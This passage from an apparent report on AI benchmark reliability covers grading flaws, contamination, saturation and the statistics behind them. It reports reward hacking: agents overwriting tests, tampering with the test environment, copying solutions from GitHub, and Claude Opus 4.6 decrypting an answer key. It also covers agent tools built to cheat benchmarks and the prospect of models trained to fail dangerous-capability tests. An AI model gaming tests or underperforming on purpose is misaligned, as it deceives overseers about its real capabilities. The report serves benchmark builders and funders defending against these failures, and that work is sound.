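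Their remedy is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Open Philanthropy partly funded. One group of checks covers task validity: whether the agent is sealed off from the answers, whether leftovers from earlier tasks have been cleared away, and whether an automatic solver can complete each task. A second group covers outcome validity, and these checks depend on the grading method. Builders who use a language model as the grader need evidence that it agrees with people, and builders who search an answer for a key phrase must make sure an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. The last group covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and known flaws.

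The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. An agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs, because it could overwrite the tests. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, gave scores that were too low because websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

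The checklist also improved CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack web applications, while the test was still in development. For one kind of attack, the scoring program looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the command had run. Fixing this and a second flaw removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Because the team included CVE-Bench's builders, this is better evidence that the checklist helps builders who want to use it than that it would expose flaws in a careless builder's work.

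Other benchmark builders have begun to assess their own work against the checklist. The appendix to *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. Funders can easily request a self-assessment like this, but someone still has to verify the answers.

A tougher check is to try to cheat the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second checklist of thirty yes-or-no questions and turns it into BenchJack, a program that uses AI agents to look for ways to cheat. The research team includes Dawn Song, whose cyberattack benchmark Good Ventures is funding. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. When the researchers alternated attacks with repairs on four of the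 better-designed benchmarks, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly all to under 10 percent.

These results measure how easily an agent could cheat, which may differ a lot from how often agents do. Unlike an ordinary agent, BenchJack can study the benchmark's code in advance and is instructed to look for weaknesses. But some models cheat without such instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues cite METR's observation that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs.

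Builders can block many shortcuts by separating the agent from the grading. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up with no network access and with all records of changes made after the original problem report removed. Dan and colleagues go further and grade each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, which discards any changes the agent made to the software around the task. Some agents had tampered with that software when they could no longer download a solution.

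### Mistakes in questions written by experts

Programming tasks taken from real projects were not written as test questions. Question sets that experts write as tests avoid that problem, but their official answers can be wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. They had outside specialists review each question and its official answer, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the decision to a second group of experts.

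HLE-Verified reviewed the 2,500 questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the resulting set than on the original. Where the original question or answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points.

The reviewers also examined the worked explanations, which don't affect a model's grade, and "uncertain" often means that they lacked the right specialist, so their review doesn't show that three-quarters of the questions were wrong. The AI auditor of Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found major faults in 137 of the 500 questions it sampled, about 27 percent. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close reading of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had wrong or physically meaningless answers. Even the lowest of these error rates would distort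 comparisons between models whose scores are a few points apart.

Some expert-written question sets are good. The same AI auditor found major faults in only 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test.

### Grading in security and safety tests

Cyberattack tests seem easier to grade correctly, because an attack either works or it doesn't. *CWE-bench* (2026) calls offensive success "self-certifying" because a working exploit proves that the attack succeeded. An audit of CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, complicates this claim. In CyberGym, the agent reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. It passes if the input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

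A crash proves that the agent found a flaw, but it may be the wrong one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) gives an example from HarfBuzz, a text-layout library. The intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. The model triggered a flaw in a different part of the library, and passed because the newer version had fixed that flaw too.

Ding and Wu examined a full run by GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, which passed 1,286 tasks (85.3 percent). They judged that 89 of the passes had triggered a different flaw, and could not decide on another 10 for lack of evidence. Counting these 99 as failures lowers the score to 78.8 percent. The grading also gave no credit to 20 inputs that triggered the right flaw, because they crashed the repaired version as well. In 338 tasks (22.4 percent), the task materials were inconsistent with one another. In 110 of these,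 the description and the official repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the recorded crash.

A small language model made many of the judgements about which flaw an input had triggered, and nobody has independently checked them. The importance of the correction also depends on the purpose of the test. The 85.3 percent figure is too high as a measure of whether a model can reproduce a particular flaw, but someone worried about attacks may find it just as alarming that a model triggered a different flaw from the intended one.

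When no program can decide whether an answer is harmful, testers often use a language model as the grader, and its errors can be much larger. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examined graders for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Some small grader models under-reported successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold. On one set of answers, they found none where human readers and larger models found many. A developer who relied on such a grader would conclude that the tested model's safeguards worked.

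Safety benchmarks also did worst in the broadest audit so far. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran their auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks. The rate was 14.1 percent for programming and 42.2 percent for safety and alignment, where about half of the problems concerned the grading. The safety figure is less certain than the others because the rate ranged from 6 of 200 tasks in one benchmark to 176 of 200 in another, and because the team's human check concentrated on the capability benchmarks that leading developers report.

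### What AI auditors can find

An audit on that scale would have been impractical with human reviewers alone. AI auditors can now read every task in a benchmark, run its tests, study failed attempts and propose repairs. The auditor independently flagged both the pylint and sympy tasks as seriously faulty.

Its findings are good leads, but a person still needs to confirm them. Human reviewers examined 56 of the major faults it had reported, fully agreeing with 73 percent and at least partly agreeing with 91 percent. To see how much it missed, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had repaired on their own. It had found 14 of them, and part of the problem in three more. Similarly, AI-led audits at Scale AI flagged 200 tasks in the last round of repairs, and engineers left 45 of them unchanged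 because the complaints were wrong.

Statistics can also narrow the search for faulty questions. A question is suspicious if models' answers to it don't fit the pattern of their other results. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged questions this way, and 81 percent of them had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

Some of the most useful checks are much simpler, such as running the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. *Veritas* (2026) found that the official solutions to a newer version of Terminal-Bench failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, at least on the researchers' computers. Dan and colleagues used a blind trial to test their corrections to underspecified instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution worked from the corrected text alone, and they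 accepted the correction only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

AI auditors find more faults in a benchmark when they can read records of other models' attempts at its tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested their auditor on eight benchmarks. Given only the tasks, it caught on average 53 percent of the major faults it found when it also had the records. A new benchmark has few such records, and faults in its tasks may stay hidden until stronger models attempt them, because weak models fail for so many other reasons.

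## Contamination: when models have seen the test

A task with clear instructions and correct grading still measures the wrong thing if the model already knows the answer. Suppose the accounting-firm task is published, and a security enthusiast writes a blog post explaining the network's weakness and the steps to the third computer. An agent whose model was trained on that post may find the code but fail on any network that nobody has described online.

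### How tasks and answers reach a model

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain benchmarks. If the collection includes only the tasks, the model still has to solve them, so its score probably rises little unless the developer also has someone work out the answers. Published solutions are a bigger problem because the model can recall an answer without working it out. Tests built from open-source software are especially vulnerable because the projects publish their own fixes.

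*Close variants* of a task are harder to classify. A model might train on fifty break-ins that differ from the accounting-firm task only in the company's name and the location of the code. It would gain some real skill, as a student does from past exam papers, but its score would rise more than its skill at other kinds of intrusion.

A model can also come across the answers during the test if its agent can search the web. A developer that pays for a test may receive the tasks in return and could train on them. Even without training on them, it can gain an advantage by using the test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it makes twenty versions, each of which would solve half of all tasks of this kind, and keeps the one that scores best on a set of 100. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors too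 high, so the developer would report about 59 percent for a model whose true rate is 50 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to succeed on the same tasks. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer may prefer a low score and could train the model to fail the tasks.

The size of the distortion depends on how many tasks leaked and how much the leak helps. Let *c* be the share of tasks that leaked, *s* the model's success rate on tasks it hasn't seen, and *m* its success rate on the leaked ones. If the leaked tasks are no easier than the others, the score is

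(1 − *c*)*s* + *cm*,

which is too high by *c*(*m* − *s*). If a fifth of the tasks leaked and the model solves 95 percent of those, a model that honestly solves 40 percent gains 11 points, while one that honestly solves 90 percent gains only one. A new dangerous-capability test, on which most models start low, therefore has a lot of room for distortion.

### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents can search the web while answering medical questions from six public question sets. Sometimes a search returned only the address of a page connected with the benchmark. In other cases the agent opened a page containing the question, or both the question and the answer.

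MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, was the most contaminated. An agent called Tongyi Deep Research found the answers online for 24 percent of its questions (507 of 2,089). The agent got more than 95 percent of those questions right, compared with 84 percent of the questions for which it found signs of the benchmark but not the answer. By the formula above, an advantage of at least 11 points on a quarter of the questions adds about three points to the score.

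The largest score inflation that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report is 4 percent, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most, so part of the difference may come from comparing questions of unequal difficulty. A different agent, Google's Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

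This kind of contamination is the easiest to detect because the agent leaves a record of its searches. Reading thousands of records requires a program, though, and the one used in this study missed about a sixth of the leaks that human readers found in one question set. Testers can also cut off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic because real attackers and doctors can look things up.

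The boundary between research and cheating isn't always clear. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, allows models to look up papers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The model broke no rule, but its success was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the author had intended.

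### Looking for traces of training data

Contamination in training is harder to establish. The obvious check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test, but most developers keep their data secret, so outsiders search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a search for 513 questions from MMLU. A question counted as contaminated if more than 30 percent of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer both appeared in the search results. That was true of 13.8 percent of the questions.

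The same paper estimates that contamination adds about 5.4 points to scores in science and technology subjects. But the estimate is accuracy multiplied by the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4, so the effect of contamination is assumed rather than measured. Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model trained on it, or that the training helped. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found overlap of 1 to 47 percent on six multiple-choice tests. Models generally did significantly better on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. Searches also miss paraphrased questions and data that a developer bought privately.

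Some benchmark builders put a *canary*, a long random string, in their files so that developers can filter the test out of their training data. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. But people who paste a task into a forum rarely copy the canary with it, so a model that can't complete the string may still have seen every task.

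An *order test* checks whether a model trained on a published file that lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should assign about the same probability to the text in any order. The tester measures that probability for the published order and for, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has only a one in a hundred chance of scoring highest. Few other methods give such a clear error rate. However, the tester needs the model's probabilities for supplied text, which companies often don't provide for closed models. The test can also miss a model that learned the tasks from scattered pages rather than from the whole file.

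### Questioning models about what they remember

In the February 2026 audit that found so many faulty tests, OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, official repair and tests, and fifteen turns to try different questions. After each turn, another model judged how much detail about the task the questioned model had revealed. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

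All three models could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the bug report, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, supplied details of a bug report about usernames and the exact pattern the fix introduced. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2, given only a fragment of a report about the login code in Django, a framework for building websites, named the function and the new condition that fixed the bug.

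The probe is strong evidence that contamination happened, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the probe doesn't show how much contamination raised any model's score. It also doesn't show how the companies rank, because the three models probably differed in capability, as OpenAI acknowledged. A model that recalls nothing when questioned may still have learned from a task in ways the questions didn't reveal.

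GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which is more direct evidence that contamination affects scores. One of these, also from Django, had tests that required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. On a test of 500 tasks, 31 successes add 6.2 points to the score. The best score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months, so memory could account for as much as half a year of apparent progress, although OpenAI didn't establish that it explains all 31 successes.

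Remembering `edit_only` isn't obviously cheating, since a good Django programmer would know what version 4.1 added. But the test was supposed to measure whether an agent could repair the older code from the report, and an equally skilled model that had never read the release notes would probably have failed.

The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model recited a complete repair. But some agents still copied solutions from GitHub during the test. A funder with evidence that models didn't memorise a benchmark still needs to know what they could look up during the test.

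### Twin tests

Researchers can also write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reported that the worst-affected models scored about 8 percent lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new set. Leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

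The comparison is convincing because the team took care to make the tests equally difficult. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models, and the team discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer. It also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in fifteen minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

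Zhang and colleagues found that models with bigger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But a contaminated model could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the team thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers.

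Scores can drop for reasons other than memorization. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists imperfect matching, extra difficulty that nobody thought to match, and models' familiarity with the old test's style. Volunteers can check the difficulty of school arithmetic in 15 minutes, but a matched version of a three-day hacking task would cost far more to check.

### Comparing public and private scores

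It is cheaper to write one set of tasks and publish only part of it, as Coefficient Giving required in 2025. Whether a builder can detect a difference between public and private scores depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the public tasks and 45 percent of the private ones. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

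where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks, and *p* is the success rate on all the tasks together. With 100 tasks in each set,

*z* = 0.15 / √(0.525 × 0.475 × 0.02) ≈ 2.1.

By convention, a *z* above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. With 30 tasks in each set, the same 15-point gap gives a *z* of about 1.2, which chance could easily produce. To detect a 5-point gap when scores are near 50 percent, a builder would need about 770 tasks in each set.

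Comparing public and private scores is a weak check for contamination in the long, realistic tasks that funders of dangerous-capability tests want most. If a builder makes forty tasks and keeps half of them private, the gap between public and private scores has to reach about 31 percentage points before it is statistically significant. Private tasks are still worth having in such a small set because their scores are cleaner, but the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that the public scores are clean too.

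The builder also has to choose the private tasks at random. Keeping the hardest tasks private would create a gap between public and private scores even without contamination, while keeping the easiest private could hide real contamination. To check the split, the tester can run models that finished training before the benchmark came out. They can't have trained on the published tasks, so any gap in their scores reflects a difference in difficulty, which the tester can subtract from the gap for newer models. On the day of delivery, every existing model meets this condition, so a funder can confirm that the split was fair, but contamination from publication will show up only in later models.

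### Defences and how they fail

| Defence | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on tasks from the public web | A developer collecting the questions when someone tests its model |
| Licence that forbids training | Use by companies that respect the terms | Breaches that outsiders can't see |
| Encryption or passwords | Automatic collection of readable answers | Readable copies elsewhere, and agents that find the key |
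| Refreshed tasks | Reliance on memory of old tasks | Training on close variants |
| Newly written tasks | Reliance on solutions that were already online | Leaks after publication |

A private set is the strongest of these defences, but to test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, believing that companies don't usually train on such data, and kept a few extra problems unused in case they were wrong. A funder can ask for an agreement that the developer won't store the questions. The sealed processors that Open Philanthropy hoped to develop would add a technical guarantee.

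Licence terms may deter a careful company, but the owner of a benchmark can't enforce them without evidence of what went into the training data.

Encryption stops web crawlers from collecting readable answers, but an AI agent can now decrypt them if the key is public. During a web-search test called BrowseComp, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the key in published code and decrypted the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the episode as *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Builders who encrypt their answers should therefore keep the key off the web.

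Refreshing a test costs money for as long as anyone uses it. If a task costs $2,000 to write and check, replacing fifty every three months costs $400,000 a year, and the builder has to run old and new tasks side by side temporarily to keep scores comparable. Some builders save money with templates that generate new versions of a problem by changing the numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that such templates cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems, so a model could master the template without learning much else.

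Newly written tasks are at least uncontaminated at first. Anthropic asked for original hacking challenges without public solutions because many existing ones were too simple or had answers online. After its audit, OpenAI recommended having experts write tasks in private, as they do for GDPval, its test of professional work. Trained reviewers also grade the GDPval answers. OpenAI admitted that this approach takes a lot of resources.

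A more radical defence is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models work offline with a collection of papers, and a solution counts only if its proof passes a computer check. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. This works because a computer can check a proof without knowing the answer in advance. Few tests of dangerous capabilities can be scored that way. Finding unknown flaws in real software comes closest, but each success would create a security risk that someone has to handle.

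### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

If a funder requires the tasks to be published, anyone can inspect them, reproduce the scores and report mistakes, but future models may train on them. Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent that, but everyone else then has to trust whoever holds them. Companies will have to do so with the private tools that the European Commission is buying. The original FrontierMath benchmark, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, shows how this arrangement can lose people's trust.

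FrontierMath's problems were new and unpublished. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but the public didn't learn this until December, when the company announced o3's high score, and the terms came out later. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, so most outsiders who might have checked the test couldn't see it.

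Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the dispute began when a contractor complained online. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and should have done so more systematically. It had approached several potential funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI.

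Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, writing publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, still wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one critic argued that a promise not to train on the problems still allows other uses, such as checking a second model that grades the first one's reasoning. McAleese's statement, if accurate, rules out such uses for o1 and o3, but the verbal agreement Besiroglu described does not.

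No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its word, but outsiders couldn't check because the set with withheld solutions wasn't ready when the company announced o3's score. OpenAI's scores also differed from Epoch AI's own. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers several innocent explanations for the difference, including a stronger scaffold, more computing power and a different selection of problems.

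Later results on withheld problems provide a partial check for contamination. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of those and 42 percent of the other 53. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but the 10-point difference is not statistically significant (*z* is about 1.3). With sets of these sizes, it would have to be about 15 points.

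On Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems, the gap was reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the 20 it didn't have. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives similar figures for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, 18 and 50 percent, and correctly concludes that there was no evidence of over-fitting. But the withheld problems may be easier for models. If they are 30 points easier, OpenAI could have gained 20 points from its access and its model would still have scored higher on the withheld problems. Results for rival companies' models on the same two groups would be more informative, since those companies never had the problems.

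Secrecy also made mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only twelve of the benchmark's problems are public. SWE-Bench Pro also had many faults, but its tasks were public, so several independent teams could examine them and debate how many were faulty.

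A funder can get some of the benefits of both arrangements. Reviewers with no stake in the scores can inspect private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the builder can promise to publish the tasks later. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95 percent. The grant agreement can also list everyone who will see the tasks and require the builder to show contributors that list before they start work. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

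## Saturation: when scores stop separating models

Even a private test with faultless grading can saturate as models improve. If the three best models solve 97, 98 and 98 percent of a set of hacking tasks, nobody can tell from those scores which model is the best hacker, or whether next year's model is better.

### Human level, stagnation and saturation

A model can match human experts on a benchmark without saturating it, because people rarely get full marks. Experts with doctorates scored 69.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, so a model that equaled them could still gain about 30 points. Human-level performance is still easy to confuse with saturation. In 2025, Coefficient Giving worried that some dangerous-capability tests were at or near saturation, and its example was LAB-Bench, a biology test it had funded, on which a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of the five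 categories.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has *stagnated*. For example, five models might all score about 40 percent because none can handle a certain kind of problem, and the next generation's scores may spread out again. A funder can wait for that or check whether faulty tasks are holding the scores down, whereas a saturated benchmark needs harder tasks.

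The highest possible score on a benchmark may be well below 100 percent. Faulty tasks limit the score a model can honestly earn on SWE-bench Verified to roughly 84 percent. The security company depthfirst similarly argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that one version of CyberGym, which gives the agent the vulnerable code and some context about the flaw, is saturated, partly because some of the remaining failures don't clearly reflect a weakness in the model. Ding and Wu's audit supports that explanation, as it found inconsistent materials in 22 percent of CyberGym's tasks.

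### Putting a number on saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into an index. Let *s*₁ be the best model's score, *s*₅ the fifth-best model's score, and *m* the number of questions used to calculate the margin of error. The standard error of the gap between the two models is

SE = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *m*}.

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and the index is

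*S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. The team calls saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

The result depends heavily on *m*. The team set *m* to the square root of *n*, the actual number of questions, instead of the more obvious *n* itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 92 percent on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88 percent. With *m* = √400 = 20, the standard error is 9.5 points, *R* is 0.42 and *S* is about 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With *m* = 400, the standard error is 2.1 points, *R* is 1.89 and *S* is about 0.03, which counts as low.

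Neither label fits well. Even with all 400 tasks counted, the gap between the first and fifth models is just under the usual 1.96 standard errors, so nobody could confidently tell them apart. Yet the index would put the benchmark in the "low" band.

The table shows the same problem in five real benchmarks. The first four columns come from the paper, and the last is the index recalculated with every question counted. MATH-500 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and LiveBench is a mixed set of questions that its builders regularly update.

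| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S* in the paper | *S* with all questions counted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

MATH-500 is almost completely saturated, with the top five models scoring between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, but using the full count of questions moves its saturation rating from "very high" to "low". The paper's version makes the opposite mistake on LiveCodeBench. It rates saturation as high, although the first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart under the full count, which is enough to separate them. Across the whole study, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band when the team switched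 to the full count. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (the rank correlation was 0.92), so the ranking is more reliable than the labels.

Questions in a benchmark can overlap, which is a good reason to count fewer than it contains. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had 250 attempts to exploit an old version of the Firefox browser, starting from 50 groups of crashes. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so the attempts mostly measured the model's ability to exploit those two. But taking the square root of the number of questions is an arbitrary correction, because it treats 400 questions as 20 and 10,000 as 100 regardless of how much they overlap.

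A more basic weakness is that the index ignores how close scores are to the ceiling. The team uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the maximum, so the second condition in its definition is always met. LiveBench gets the highest value in the table although its best models scored only about 79 percent, and the paper attributes this to stagnation. The formula also rates a benchmark as slightly more saturated when scores are near the middle of the range. If the two models in the earlier example scored 52 and 48 percent instead of 92 and 88, leaving about half the tasks unsolved, *S* would rise from 0.84 to 0.94, because scores near the middle have larger errors.

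### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which AI developers use regularly in their own reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 rated very high. Counting all the questions can only lower the index, so 29 is a high estimate of how many had stopped separating the best models. The sample includes few tests of dangerous skills and omits both Cybench and LAB-Bench.

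The team reports in its abstract that saturation increases with age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, and among those more than five years old, 54.5 percent were. The team acknowledges that this trend was not statistically significant. Age and test size did stand out in a model that considered many properties together, but a model with so many factors can fit 60 data points closely by chance. For a funder, the rate among young benchmarks matters more than the trend. If four in ten are saturated within two years, a benchmark funded by a three-year grant may well be saturated before the grant ends.

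Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index depends on the number of questions. For the same scores of 92 and 88 percent, *S* is 0.91 with 100 questions and 0.41 with 10,000. More questions make a small gap easier to detect, but they don't give a model that has mastered the material anything new to learn, so a larger test may delay saturation only a little.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, stayed difficult for years. This is plausible because experts can write harder questions than crowd workers. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, and 60 benchmarks are too few to fully separate the effect of expert authorship from the effect of age.

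The team found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and rejected the idea that privacy slows it. This is the finding most likely to mislead funders, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. There would be a 7 percent chance of that result if privacy made no difference and about half of all benchmarks were saturated. Private test sets are still worth having because they prevent contamination, but they should not be expected to prevent saturation that comes from real improvements in models.

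### Why a small test gives a blurred score

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, harder questions and published margins of error. The first of these is expensive for the long, realistic tasks that test dangerous skills, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy was ready to accept as few as ten or twenty. The 95 percent margin of error for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

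With 20 tasks and a score of 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/20), or about 22 points either way. A model that solves ten of the 20 might have a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 72 percent on tasks of that kind. The margin is about 15 points with 40 tasks, 7 with 200 and 3.5 with 800. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, a builder has to write four times as many tasks to halve it.

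Repeating each task helps less than it seems to. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks give a good estimate of how often the model solves those 20, but they can't show whether the builder happened to choose tasks that suit the model.

The formula also fails at the top of the scale. If a model solves all 20 tasks, *p* is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. A better method is to find how low the true success rate could be before a perfect score became very unlikely. A model with a true rate of 86 percent would solve 20 out of 20 about 5 percent of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. Two models could therefore both get full marks even if one fails on a seventh of similar tasks and the other almost never fails.

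Awarding partial credit can make a small test more precise. If it reduced the standard deviation of task scores from 50 points, the figure for a pass-or-fail test at 50 percent, to 30 points (an invented figure), the margin of error with 20 tasks would fall from 22 points to 13. Comparing models task by task also helps. Suppose two models get the same result on 34 of 40 tasks, and only the first model solves the other six. Chance would produce a result this one-sided about 3 percent of the time. The models' scores differ by only 15 points, whereas a gap of about 22 points would be needed to separate them by their totals alone near the middle of the scale.

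### Cybench: from eleven minutes to every task

Stanford researchers built the Cybench benchmark and expected it to last. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes its forty puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions, in which teams race to break into a prepared system and retrieve a secret string. In one puzzle, the files contain the username and password for a login page, and a programming mistake lets the attacker skip the one-time code that the page requests next.

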